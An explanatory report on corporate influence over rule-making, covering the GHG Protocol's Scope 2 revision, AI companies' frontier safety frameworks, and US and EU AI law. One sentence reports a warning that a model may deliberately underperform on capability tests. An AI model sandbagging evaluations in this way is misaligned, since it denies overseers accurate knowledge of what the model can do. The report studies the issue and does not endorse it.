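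| Buyer | All renewables | Solar only | Wind only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies and other non-utility buyers | 1.57* | 1.58* | 1.10 |
| Utilities | 1.39 | 2.29* | 0.92 |

*Megawatts added per megawatt under contract. An asterisk marks results statistically above 1.*

A result of 1 means only that the contracted project appeared in the county, which would be true whether or not the contract caused it. Backstrom and colleagues interpret results above 1 as a sign of additional growth. A contract might lead to such growth by helping to bring power lines that later projects can use. But a county that becomes attractive for some other reason would draw projects with and without contracts, and this could show up in the regression as an effect of the contracts.

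Still, the study is some evidence that corporate solar contracts help, and two of its authors, Gillenwater and Brander, are critics of the market-based method. They warn against claiming that every project or megawatt under contract is additional. Salesforce, a software company, funded the study through a grant to Gillenwater's institute.

### Matching by the hour

A contract can pay for a new plant and still leave a company dependent on fossil fuels for much of the day. Suppose a data centre uses 10 MWh an hour, or 240 MWh a day, and has a contract with a solar farm that produces 30 MWh an hour for eight hours a day. The totals match, so the company reports zero emissions from its electricity. But the data centre uses only 80 MWh while the solar farm is producing, and draws the other 160 MWh, two-thirds of its demand, from the grid the rest of the time. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*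 (2025) likewise reports that companies that match 100% of their annual use may still rely on carbon-emitting grid power for over half of their demand.

The solar farm's surplus replaces other generation at midday. Whether that offsets the emissions from power drawn at night depends on which plants cut back at noon, which run after dark, and whether the farm displaces another solar farm that a developer would have built anyway.

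Hourly matching requires a company to buy clean power generated in the same hour it uses electricity. In a 2024 study, Xu, Ricks and colleagues at Princeton modelled annual and hourly matching for the US power system. SciTechDaily reports that annual matching did almost nothing to reduce long-term emissions, and that hourly matching was the only strategy they tested that consistently reduced them. To match its use at night, a company must pay for storage or for clean plants that run after dark, which the market is less likely to supply otherwise.

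Later findings mostly point in the same direction. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that certificates bought without a contract for power lead to essentially no new capacity. Full annual matching still leaves a mismatch between when power is generated and when it is used, but generation and storage at the data centre can close it. The paper's data also show higher power prices and more fossil generation near data centres around the release of AI models. This supports the paper's concern about demand but does not test certificates directly.

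*Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) surveys research on plants that make hydrogen from electricity. In the studies it reviews, hourly matching kept the plants' emissions low, while results for annual matching varied with assumptions about additionality. EPRI's *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies* finds that hourly matching can reduce emissions, but that the effect depends on policy, region and available technology. An hourly rule also does not guarantee additionality, since a company can match its night-time electricity use with output from a wind farm that a developer had already planned.

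### Which purchases made a difference

Most of the evidence suggests that loose certificates bought a year or two at a time did little to cut emissions. They may have added a little capacity, especially since prices rose, but a company could follow the 2015 rules and report zero emissions while leaving the power system almost unchanged.

Whether long contracts cut emissions is harder to judge, because it depends on what developers would have built without them. O'Shaughnessy notes that less than 10% of new off-site renewable capacity in 2023 came online without a long-term contract, and doubts that utilities could have replaced corporate buyers at the same pace. In the Princeton model, other demand largely replaces corporate buyers. Data on projects that failed to find a buyer or a lender would help settle this, but Backstrom and colleagues had none.

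## How have companies shaped the rewriting of the electricity rule?

The GHG Protocol began a formal revision of its 2015 Scope 2 rules in 2022 and had not finished it by December 2026. It drafted a much stricter rule, put it out for public comment, and then sent it back for more work. Some of the world's largest electricity buyers funded the Protocol, paid for research, met its staff and signed letters, though they did not all want the same rule.

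### Who decides

A Technical Working Group of about 45 experts develops the Scope 2 proposals. It first met in October 2024, according to NewClimate Institute (2024), which expected the whole revision to finish by late 2026. The group sends its recommendations to an 11-member Independent Standards Board, which must approve any new rule by a two-thirds majority. A Steering Committee, also with 11 members, then checks that everyone followed the procedure, but it has no mandate to reopen the substance.

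Cullenward sorted the members of both bodies by employer:

| | Standards Board | Steering Committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business and finance | 5 | 8 |
| Academia and research | 4 | 0 |
| Environmental groups | 0 | 2 |
| Government and standards bodies | 2 | 1 |

Two-thirds of 11 means 8 votes, so any four Board members can block a rule. The five from business could do it if they voted together, and so could the four researchers. The business members work for Samsung Electronics, Dow, LEGO, Moody's and an investment firm, and neither body has a member who represents Amazon, Meta, Google or Microsoft. (Cullenward, who is one of the four researchers, also has an appointment at Google.)

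Board members' votes are secret, even from one another. According to Cullenward, the members are bound by non-disclosure agreements, and the Board has published no minutes since it started meeting in September 2024, though its terms of reference require them. The working groups are more open, and the Protocol publishes most of their slides and papers.

### What the 2025 proposal would change

In July 2025 the Board approved a draft for public consultation, which ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes the main changes. Companies would still publish a location-based and a market-based figure, as they have since the compromise of 2015, but large companies would have to use hourly matching for the market-based figure. The plants behind their certificates would also have to be "deliverable", meaning the power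 could plausibly reach where the company uses it.

Take again the company that uses 100,000 MWh a year on a grid with average emissions of 0.4 tonnes per MWh. It has bought certificates for all of it, so under the 2015 rules it reports zero. Suppose that the plants behind its certificates are on the same grid, but that they cover only 60% of its use when matched hour by hour. The other 40,000 MWh now need an emission factor, and the choice of factor matters a lot:

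- At the grid average: 40,000 × 0.4 = 16,000 tonnes
- At a fossil fuel factor of 0.8: 40,000 × 0.8 = 32,000 tonnes

The proposal would forbid the grid average and require the company to use the residual mix, which would now also leave out the clean power that utilities supply to all customers as standard. If no residual mix is available, the company would have to use a fossil factor, either the average for the grid's fossil fuel plants or the factor for a fuel such as gas or coal.

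On the example grid, half the power comes from wind and half from fossil fuel plants that emit 0.8 tonnes per MWh. If only this company claims wind power, the residual mix is 400,000 tonnes / 940,000 MWh = 0.426 tonnes per MWh, and the company reports about 17,000 tonnes. If customers have claimed all the wind power, only fossil power is left and the company reports 32,000 tonnes. Its figure therefore rises from zero to between 17,000 and 32,000 tonnes, though it buys and uses what it did before.

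The company would also no longer meet its climate target. It had promised to cut its total emissions of 100,000 tonnes by 40%, and it did this with certificates alone, leaving only its 60,000 tonnes of Scope 1 emissions. Under the proposal, its total would be between 77,000 and 92,000 tonnes, a cut of 8% to 23%. To get back to 60,000, it would have to pay for batteries or clean plants that run at night, or move some of its electricity use to the hours when its wind or solar farms are producing.

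The draft softened this in several ways. Companies below a size threshold could keep matching by the year, which would exempt most organisations. Those without hourly meter data could use a standard profile of when similar customers use power. A "legacy clause" would let companies keep counting long-term contracts they had already signed. If the clause fully covered its contracts, the example company could keep reporting zero until they ran out.

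There are fair reasons for both the exemption and the clause. A small firm may have no way to get hourly data, and a company that signed a 15-year contract under the old rules did nothing wrong. But the clause would benefit the big technology firms most, because they already hold the most contracts.

### Google against Amazon and Meta

In March 2023, Google proposed matching by grid and by hour, according to the Financial Times investigation in The Irish Times. The company argued that certificates from elsewhere let buyers understate their reliance on fossil fuels.

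Amazon, Meta and other companies in a lobby group called the Emissions First Partnership instead proposed that companies should be able to use certificates from anywhere in the world and get more credit for clean power on dirty grids. A company would estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide its clean power had displaced and subtract them from its own emissions.

Suppose the example company, with 40,000 tonnes by location, buys power from a wind farm on a coal-heavy grid where each MWh displaces 0.8 tonnes. It needs 50,000 MWh to reach zero. On a cleaner grid, where each MWh displaces 0.1 tonnes, it needs 400,000. The rule would therefore steer its money to the dirtiest grids, which is the best argument for it. Lee Taylor, the chief executive of REsurety, asked where his $10 would "reduce carbon the furthest". (REsurety sells data that companies would need under this approach.)

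Displaced tonnes are a weak measure because they depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. If a developer would have built the wind farm anyway, the company subtracts 40,000 tonnes that it did nothing to avoid. Brander called this kind of offsetting "a Trojan horse in your greenhouse gas accounts". The Partnership dismissed the criticism as "shock over substance" and said it did not advocate using carbon credits to offset emissions from electricity. Google's plan does not solve the problem either, since it does not test whether a project would have been built anyway.

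Both camps asked for rules that suited what they already bought. EPRI reports that Google and Microsoft try to buy clean power on the same regional grid and match it to their data centres' use by the hour, while Meta and Amazon look for the places where new clean power would displace the most emissions. The pattern extends to firms that sell power or advice, as McDonnell (2025), in *Tech giants clash over how to measure their carbon footprint*, found when he asked them:

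| Company | Position on mandatory hourly matching | What it buys or sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | For | Aims to buy clean power for every hour |
| Constellation | For | Runs the most nuclear plants in the US, which generate day and night |
| Amazon and Meta | Against | Buy clean power where it displaces the most emissions |
| Schneider Electric | Against | Advises companies on power contracts |

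(Microsoft told the Financial Times in 2024 that it favoured more time- and location-specific rules, but it had not publicly endorsed either proposal.)

This overlap is weaker evidence of gaming than it looks. A company that sincerely believes in hourly matching will both buy power that way and argue for the rule, and the same goes for a company that believes in displacing coal in India. Google's preferred rule would hurt it somewhat, because its reported figure would rise for every hour in which it fell short. But the rule would presumably hurt unprepared competitors more, so Google could still benefit. Amazon defended its position by saying that it is a very different company from Google and so has a different approach, which may well be true but is an odd argument for a rule that everyone has to follow.

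### Money, research and meetings

Companies in both camps fund the GHG Protocol. Its list of current funders includes Google, Microsoft and Constellation from one camp, and Meta, Apple and Salesforce from the other. Amazon is listed as a recent funder and told the Financial Times that it last gave money in 2022. The Bezos Earth Fund, the philanthropy of Amazon's founder, gave the Protocol $9.25 million in 2023 and is a major funder of the World Resources Institute, which helps run the Protocol.

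The Fund replied that it had "no desire to influence the outcome" and that it backed the Protocol because its method of measuring carbon footprints was the most widely recognised. The Protocol said that funders get no "special access", though its lawyers were considering a cooling-off period for past donors. Two years after the grant, the Board approved a draft that Amazon strongly opposed, which is mild evidence that the money had not bought a lenient rule by then.

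Companies also pay for research. In October 2025, InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, reported in *Big Tech's Battle for the Future of Emissions Accounting* that the largest technology companies were using sponsored research to advance the accounting metrics they preferred. The Financial Times had found examples the year before. Amazon funded a paper arguing that companies operating in "more challenging markets" should be able to buy certificates from other countries. Meta sponsored a report by the consultancy E3 in favour of flexible rules. E3 presented it to academics at a closed meeting at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory in June 2024. According to one person who was there, Amazon and Meta sent staff to argue the same case.

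Amazon said that it pays for independent research to get expert analysis and encourage different points of view, and E3 said the report was consistent with what it had argued before. Even if both statements are true, the research can still tilt the debate, because a sponsor can pay researchers who already agree with it to write more. The Protocol then receives more papers on one side. A sponsored paper may still be right, and readers can check its model and data to find out. Sponsors also sometimes pay their opponents. Salesforce, which opposes mandatory hourly matching, funded the county study by Backstrom and colleagues.

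Companies have also put staff time into the process. In May 2024 Amazon, Meta and the oil company Chevron were on the list of confirmed attendees for a meeting with the Protocol's staff, and Amazon and Chevron confirmed that they went. Craig Hanson of the World Resources Institute replied that the Protocol had held "hundreds" of meetings with people from government, business and charities. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of secret favours, but it doesn't address the simpler problem that a company with a large policy team can attend far more meetings than a university department.

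Public statements probably cover only part of the lobbying. Most of the energy and technology companies McDonnell spoke to would say very little on the record, and the renewable developer NextEra declined to comment. In *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight*, Worland (2026) writes that executives who have been talking freely turn guarded or go quiet when he brings up the subject.

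### What the consultation found

The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of them, and NGOs and academics 13%.

The most prominent opposition came in a joint letter. ESG Today reported that 48 companies with combined annual revenue of over $4.7 trillion signed it, including Amazon, Apple, General Motors and Salesforce. They urged the Protocol to make hourly matching and deliverability optional, arguing that the stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean energy, raise electricity prices and slow decarbonisation, while making the accounts only slightly more accurate. Other signatories included E3, REsurety and energy developers such as Statkraft and Vattenfall, which sell to the companies concerned. But the environmental investor network Ceres also signed, as did Patagonia and Oatly, which have built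 their brands on environmental concern.

McDonnell writes that the operator of a data centre in a cloudy, windless place, or a firm too small to get a good price on a long contract, would have to choose between higher bills and higher reported emissions. Aaron Bergman of the research institute Resources for the Future told him that the cost and trouble could lead companies to sign fewer contracts, "which would be bad for emissions". An article from the institute, *Is Accuracy the Right Criterion for Updating Greenhouse Gas Accounting Standards*, states the disagreement in its title.

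Only 22% of respondents strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, and only 12% of businesses did. Business outnumbered everyone else, but this does not fully explain the result. If the 12% applies to the whole group of companies, industry groups and consultants, it accounts for 0.62 × 12 = 7.4 of the 22 percentage points. The other 14.6 points came from the remaining 38% of respondents, so about 38% of them (14.6 / 38) were strongly in favour. That is three times the share among businesses, but it is still a minority. (Some others may have favoured the proposal less strongly.)

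NGOs and academics were about evenly split on hourly matching. *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting*, from the American environmental group NRDC, warns that some corporate giants are proposing an offsetting approach that would weaken climate targets and open loopholes. An NRDC staff member sits on the Steering Committee. Ceres and WattTime, a non-profit that calculates the emissions effects of electricity use, signed the companies' letter. Deliverability had more support than hourly matching. More NGOs, academics, government bodies and consultants supported it than opposed it, while companies were mostly against it.

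Brander, an academic who had spent a decade criticising the 2015 rules, wrote one of the harshest reviews of the draft. In *Six things wrong with the GHG Protocol's proposals* (2025), he expects many companies to match by the hour only when certificates are cheap, which is when existing plants produce more clean power than anyone needs. They would avoid the hours in which buying clean power might lead to new plants. The rule might also discourage some companies from signing long contracts, because they could not count any output that failed to match their own use. He wants either a limit on the age of the plants or a test of additionality, and a separate account of the emissions that a company's purchases and power use cause.

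Brander also points out that a company could contract directly with a gas plant and never have to show this in its figures. Companies on both sides of the argument plan to use gas power. Fortune (2026) reports that three gas plants will supply a huge Meta data centre in Louisiana while Meta invests in solar power elsewhere, and that two new gas plants will help power a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, offset by solar power elsewhere in the state. Google plans to buy electricity from a gas plant in Illinois whose carbon dioxide emissions would be captured and stored underground. Because gas plants run at night, Meta and Microsoft could probably use less of that solar power to lower their market-based figures under the draft, but readers would still not learn who had ordered the gas.

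Tim Mohin, the Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard" but that they disagreed about what it should be. Low support for the draft therefore did not mean that people liked the existing rules. Some opponents thought the draft was too strict, and others thought it wouldn't achieve enough. The exemptions and the legacy clause got broad support, though some respondents argued that they would make the rule less effective.

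### The Board's decision of July 2026

In July 2026 the Board asked the working group to refine several market-based approaches that "reflect different theories of change". Hourly matching is still one of the plans, but no longer the only one. The group will also reconsider a method, which the Protocol had earlier moved to a separate project, for companies to report how their investments affect distant grids. This is close to what the Emissions First Partnership wanted, although much depends on whether companies could subtract those effects from their Scope 2 figure or would have to report them separately.

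The working group planned to meet again in September 2026. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) forecast a second consultation later that year and a new standard in 2027, so companies are still using the 2015 rules. John Powers, formerly of Schneider Electric, told Trellis that fewer businesses had signed wind and solar contracts in 2026, partly because data centres had pushed up prices and partly because companies were waiting to see what the new rules would be.

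Companies clearly influenced this decision, and the consultation is the best evidence of it. The Board approved the strict draft in 2025, after years of donations, sponsored papers and meetings. It changed direction only after businesses had objected in large numbers, and the Protocol says the Board acted after reviewing the feedback. There is much less evidence that the donations and sponsored research made a difference. They may have helped to produce the exemptions or persuade some of the academics who objected, but nobody has documented either.

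Company influence alone would not amount to capture. The Protocol's criteria rank scientific integrity first, ahead of whether a rule is easy to follow, so the Board would seriously depart from its stated purpose if it gave up an accurate rule because companies found it expensive. But respondents disagreed about whether hourly matching makes the accounts more accurate. Many rejected that premise of the draft, saying that the market-based method records what a company buys and not what it uses, so the hour is irrelevant. Researchers with no obvious stake were also split, and there is no final rule to judge yet. If the Board's votes were public, outsiders could at least see whether its business members and its researchers had voted differently.

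### Going around the Protocol

A company that dislikes the Protocol's rules can also support a different rule-maker. In October 2025 ExxonMobil and other large companies launched Carbon Measures, a coalition that promotes ledger-based carbon accounting. The idea resembles the "E-ledgers" of the accounting scholars Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna. A steel mill would record the emissions from making each tonne of steel and pass them on to the carmaker that buys it, much as it passes on its costs. The carmaker would add its own emissions and pass the total on to the car's buyer.

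A system like this would avoid much of the double counting in Scope 3, where the same tonne can appear in many companies' accounts, and it would use suppliers' own data instead of industry averages. It would also suit an oil company, which would report the emissions from producing petrol but not from burning it, because the ledger passes emissions only down the supply chain. Under the Protocol, the emissions from burning petrol count in the oil company's Scope 3 as well as in the driver's own emissions. Ledgers don't resolve the argument over electricity, because somebody still has to decide which power plant's emissions go to which customer.

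The Science Based Targets initiative has made hourly matching optional for now in its new corporate net-zero standard, without waiting for the Protocol. The joint letter had asked the Protocol to do the same. Holder (2026), in *Could new SBTi standards force corporates to overhaul their clean power claims?*, reports that the standard's guidance on how companies should validate claims of 100% renewable power could still significantly affect how they present their climate action.

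Companies can also change what they promise. In November 2026 Amazon set a new goal for the carbon intensity of its electricity (emissions per unit of power) across its global operations. Clancy (2026), in *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge*, describes the goal as an acknowledgement of the rising power demand of its data centres. An intensity goal is useful for a growing company because it tracks how clean its power is, regardless of how much it uses. But if the example company doubled its electricity use to 200,000 MWh and cut its intensity from 0.4 to 0.25 tonnes per MWh, it could announce a 37.5% fall in intensity while its emissions rose from 40,000 to 50,000 tonnes.

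## Who writes the rules by which AI companies measure their own safety?

Most companies that report emissions from electricity follow the GHG Protocol, even if they lobby to change it. AI companies have no equivalent standard for safety. Each developer writes its own safety framework and sets its own capability thresholds.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve had done so, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, while six others, among them Mistral and Zhipu, had not. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025.

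### The bodies around the companies

Several other bodies publish guidance on testing AI models for danger, but developers can ignore most of it.

| Rule-writer | Who sits on it | Who pays | Force of its texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each AI company | Its own staff and managers | The company | Voluntary, unless a law makes the company follow its own framework |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Its members | Voluntary |
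| NIST and CAISI | US government staff | US taxpayers | Voluntary guidance |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government staff | British taxpayers | Advisory |
| ISO/IEC committees | Experts from national standards bodies | Largely the experts' employers | Voluntary, unless a law or contract cites them |
| METR | Its own researchers | Donors | None beyond its reputation |

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the industry has to a shared rule-maker. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report based mainly on members' own practices, describes three ways to test whether a model could help someone make, say, a biological weapon:

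- The developer compares the model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, it passes.
- The developer tests a skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as carrying out laboratory procedures.
- The developer asks novices to work through a simulation of the attack, some with the model and some without, and measures how much the model helps.

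These tests differ greatly in cost and in how much they can prove. The Forum describes a sensible sequence in which developers start with the comparison and move to harder tests when the easier ones can't rule out danger. But it adds that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions "may be equally valid". Each developer judges its own rigour, so a company could hardly break this rule.

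NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, takes comments from companies on its drafts but writes the final text itself. Its 2023 risk management framework explains how to identify and measure AI risks, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department changed its name and mission in 2025 without a vote in Congress. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill that would establish CAISI by law and have the Commerce Secretary choose its director.

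But a law would not give CAISI enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal to make new models go through CAISI before release. It concluded that the requirement would work only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with every major release.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. It also shares the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report with Mila, a Canadian research institute. The Report has advisers from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, but it reviews evidence and does not endorse particular policies.

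ISO and IEC, two private organisations, write international standards through committees of national delegates, many of whom work for companies. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company can be certified under it without showing what its models can do.

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI models can do, helped invent the safety framework in 2023, under an earlier name. It runs on donations, but it needs developers' permission to test unreleased models. Other evaluators sell services to the companies they assess. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out this conflict of interest and notes that outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independence, covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

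### How a company's own rule becomes law

California and New York have made it a legal duty for large developers to have a framework and follow it, while leaving most of the contents to the developers. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) works like this:

1. A developer of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue writes a framework. The law lists ten topics it must cover, such as capability thresholds, outside testers and cybersecurity. The developer decides what to promise on each.
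2. The developer publishes the framework on its website and must then comply with it.
3. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year. It can amend the framework at any time, without anyone's permission or advance notice, but has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
4. If the developer breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can.

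Suppose a framework says that outside experts will examine any model that scores above 60% on a test of hacking skills, and a new model scores 65%. If the company releases it without that review, it risks the penalty. But it could instead raise the threshold to 70%, release the model the next day and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. As long as those reasons aren't misleading, which the law forbids, the company doesn't seem to have broken any promise. Stelling and colleagues note that the meaning of "violation" is still legally unclear, so a court might disagree. The public at least learns about the change, which a company could have made silently before SB 53.

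The penalty is small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer that only just qualifies, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Bad publicity would probably cost either of them more.

A law that penalises broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. xAI's framework says that the company "may" temporarily shut down a system under certain conditions, and Google DeepMind's says that safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary". Since neither statement commits the company to act, a breach would be difficult to prove in court.

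SB 53 came partly from outside the industry. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Still, lawmakers started from what companies were already doing, and in the law's opening findings they credit the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice. Disclosure laws similarly gave legal force to a voluntary private standard for carbon, the GHG Protocol, though that standard at least set the same rules for every company.

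New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), contains the same duty to publish and follow a framework and the same 30-day deadline for explaining changes to it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a version with maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

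Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the original bill because it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the bill into line with California's law. Vagueness is a good reason to rewrite the duties, but it doesn't explain the 90% cut in fines. A wish to match California would explain it.

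New York went further than California by creating an office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can write rules and require more reporting. Developers pay for the office through a compulsory charge, which is safer than the GHG Protocol's reliance on donations because a company that dislikes a rule cannot withdraw its money.

The new office has no explicit duty to decide how good a framework must be. The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would require the office to set minimum standards by July 2028, after consulting academics, civil society and developers. Companies would then no longer set their own standards, but the bill has not become law.

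### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work or have worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn mostly from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

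Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

These are the criteria on which companies did worst:

- Unknown dangers: no company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk that it wasn't already looking for.
- Outside findings: all twelve scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what external evaluators report.
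- Risk tolerance: only Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored above 10% for setting out how much risk they would accept, and Meta's 22% was the highest.
- Measurable safeguards: no company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets, such as a maximum share of attempts to get round the safeguards that may succeed.
- Internal audit: seven of the twelve scored 0%.

Without a stated risk tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold is in the right place. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say how likely such harm would have to be to be unacceptable. Its framework is compatible with a limit of one in ten or one in a million, which would require very different thresholds.

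A grading scheme is also a measurement convention, and the ranking depends on its weights. The right-hand column below averages the three groups other than governance.

| Company | Score of Stelling and colleagues | Score without governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |

OpenAI would then lead, and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, would fall from third to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Other graders disagree more sharply. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. But no reasonable choice of weights would make the study's scores good, because no company reached 50% in any of the four groups.

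The study graded documents, so a careful company that publishes little could score badly, and a company could earn marks for a threshold it had set far too high. The study also deliberately used a demanding standard that mature industries took decades to reach. Its grades are becoming outdated, as Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. The timing looks bad, although the draft had never been binding and xAI may have had other reasons to drop them. If a company subject to SB 53 removed thresholds from a published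 framework today, it would have to give its reasons.

Another weakness is the "marginal risk" clause, which the researchers found at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Anthropic's version, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because it would be adding little to the total risk. This is logical for a single company, but if every developer adopts such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

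### Should companies write these rules?

The best argument for company-led rules is speed. A developer can rewrite its framework in weeks, while New York's proposed minimum standards would not be due until July 2028. By then developers will have released several more generations of models, and a test officials wrote in 2026 could be useless.

Companies also have access and practical knowledge that outsiders lack. They can test a model during training, and their staff know many of the ways test results can be misleading. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a low score may mean that a model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed, rather than that it lacked the ability. When one company publishes a framework with a detailed threshold, its competitors also find it harder to argue that setting one is impractical.

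These are good reasons to involve companies, but weaker reasons to leave them in charge. A developer can give government testers access to an unreleased model. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five leading developers to cover, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors.

The scores also suggest that a lack of knowledge isn't the main problem, since a typical company could triple its score by copying what its competitors already do. The gap is widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best existing practices combined would score 75%. Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no new science, so companies most likely have not wanted the constraint. In risk analysis, however, even the best existing practices combined would score only 39%, and regulators who wrote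 the rules themselves would face the same gaps in the science.

Companies try to shape legislation as well as their own frameworks. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and argues that it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The draft is good evidence of what Anthropic wanted, but not that lawmakers adopted any of it.

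### Who would set the tests under the federal bills

Congress had not passed a law on advanced AI by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The first of the current proposals was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would also have overridden new state laws on audits and risk disclosure for the most advanced models, as the newsletter Policy Gradients explains.

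Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom praised the July bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argued that lawmakers cannot write perfect rules for a technology this hard to measure, and that a competitive market of independent verifiers would work better. Competition might well produce better tests, but it could also reward the most lenient verifiers unless they are held accountable for what happens afterwards, as Freedman says they should be.

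By December there were three serious proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that under all three a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws. They differ in what happens around the tests:

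- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

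Any of these would formally move the choice of tests from the companies to the government. The new regulator would still need people who know how to test advanced models, and many of them work for the developers. CAISI's limited capacity suggests that the regulator might be unable to run its own tests, in which case it may have to accept the companies' methods.

Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force, which deals with advanced AI, has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The auditors will need a standard to audit against, and the obvious choice is the developer's own framework.

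## How far did companies shape Europe's AI rules?

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies cannot simply write their own safety rules and promise to follow them, as they can in California. But the Act leaves many key terms open. For example, the maker of a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must reduce the risks to people's health, safety and rights to an "acceptable" level, but the Act gives no figure for that level.

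The detail comes from two kinds of document, and AI companies helped to shape both.

| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT |
| Who drafts it | JTC 21, a committee of two private standards bodies | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed |
| What a company gains by following it | A legal presumption that it complies | A recognised way to show that it complies, without the presumption |
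| Position in December 2026 | One standard in force, the rest in development | In use since 2025 |

### What a company gains by following a standard

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The European Commission described how the process works in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard on part of the Act.
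2. Experts in JTC 21 draft it. They join through their national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany.
3. Anyone can comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and then the national bodies vote.
4. The Commission checks the result. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

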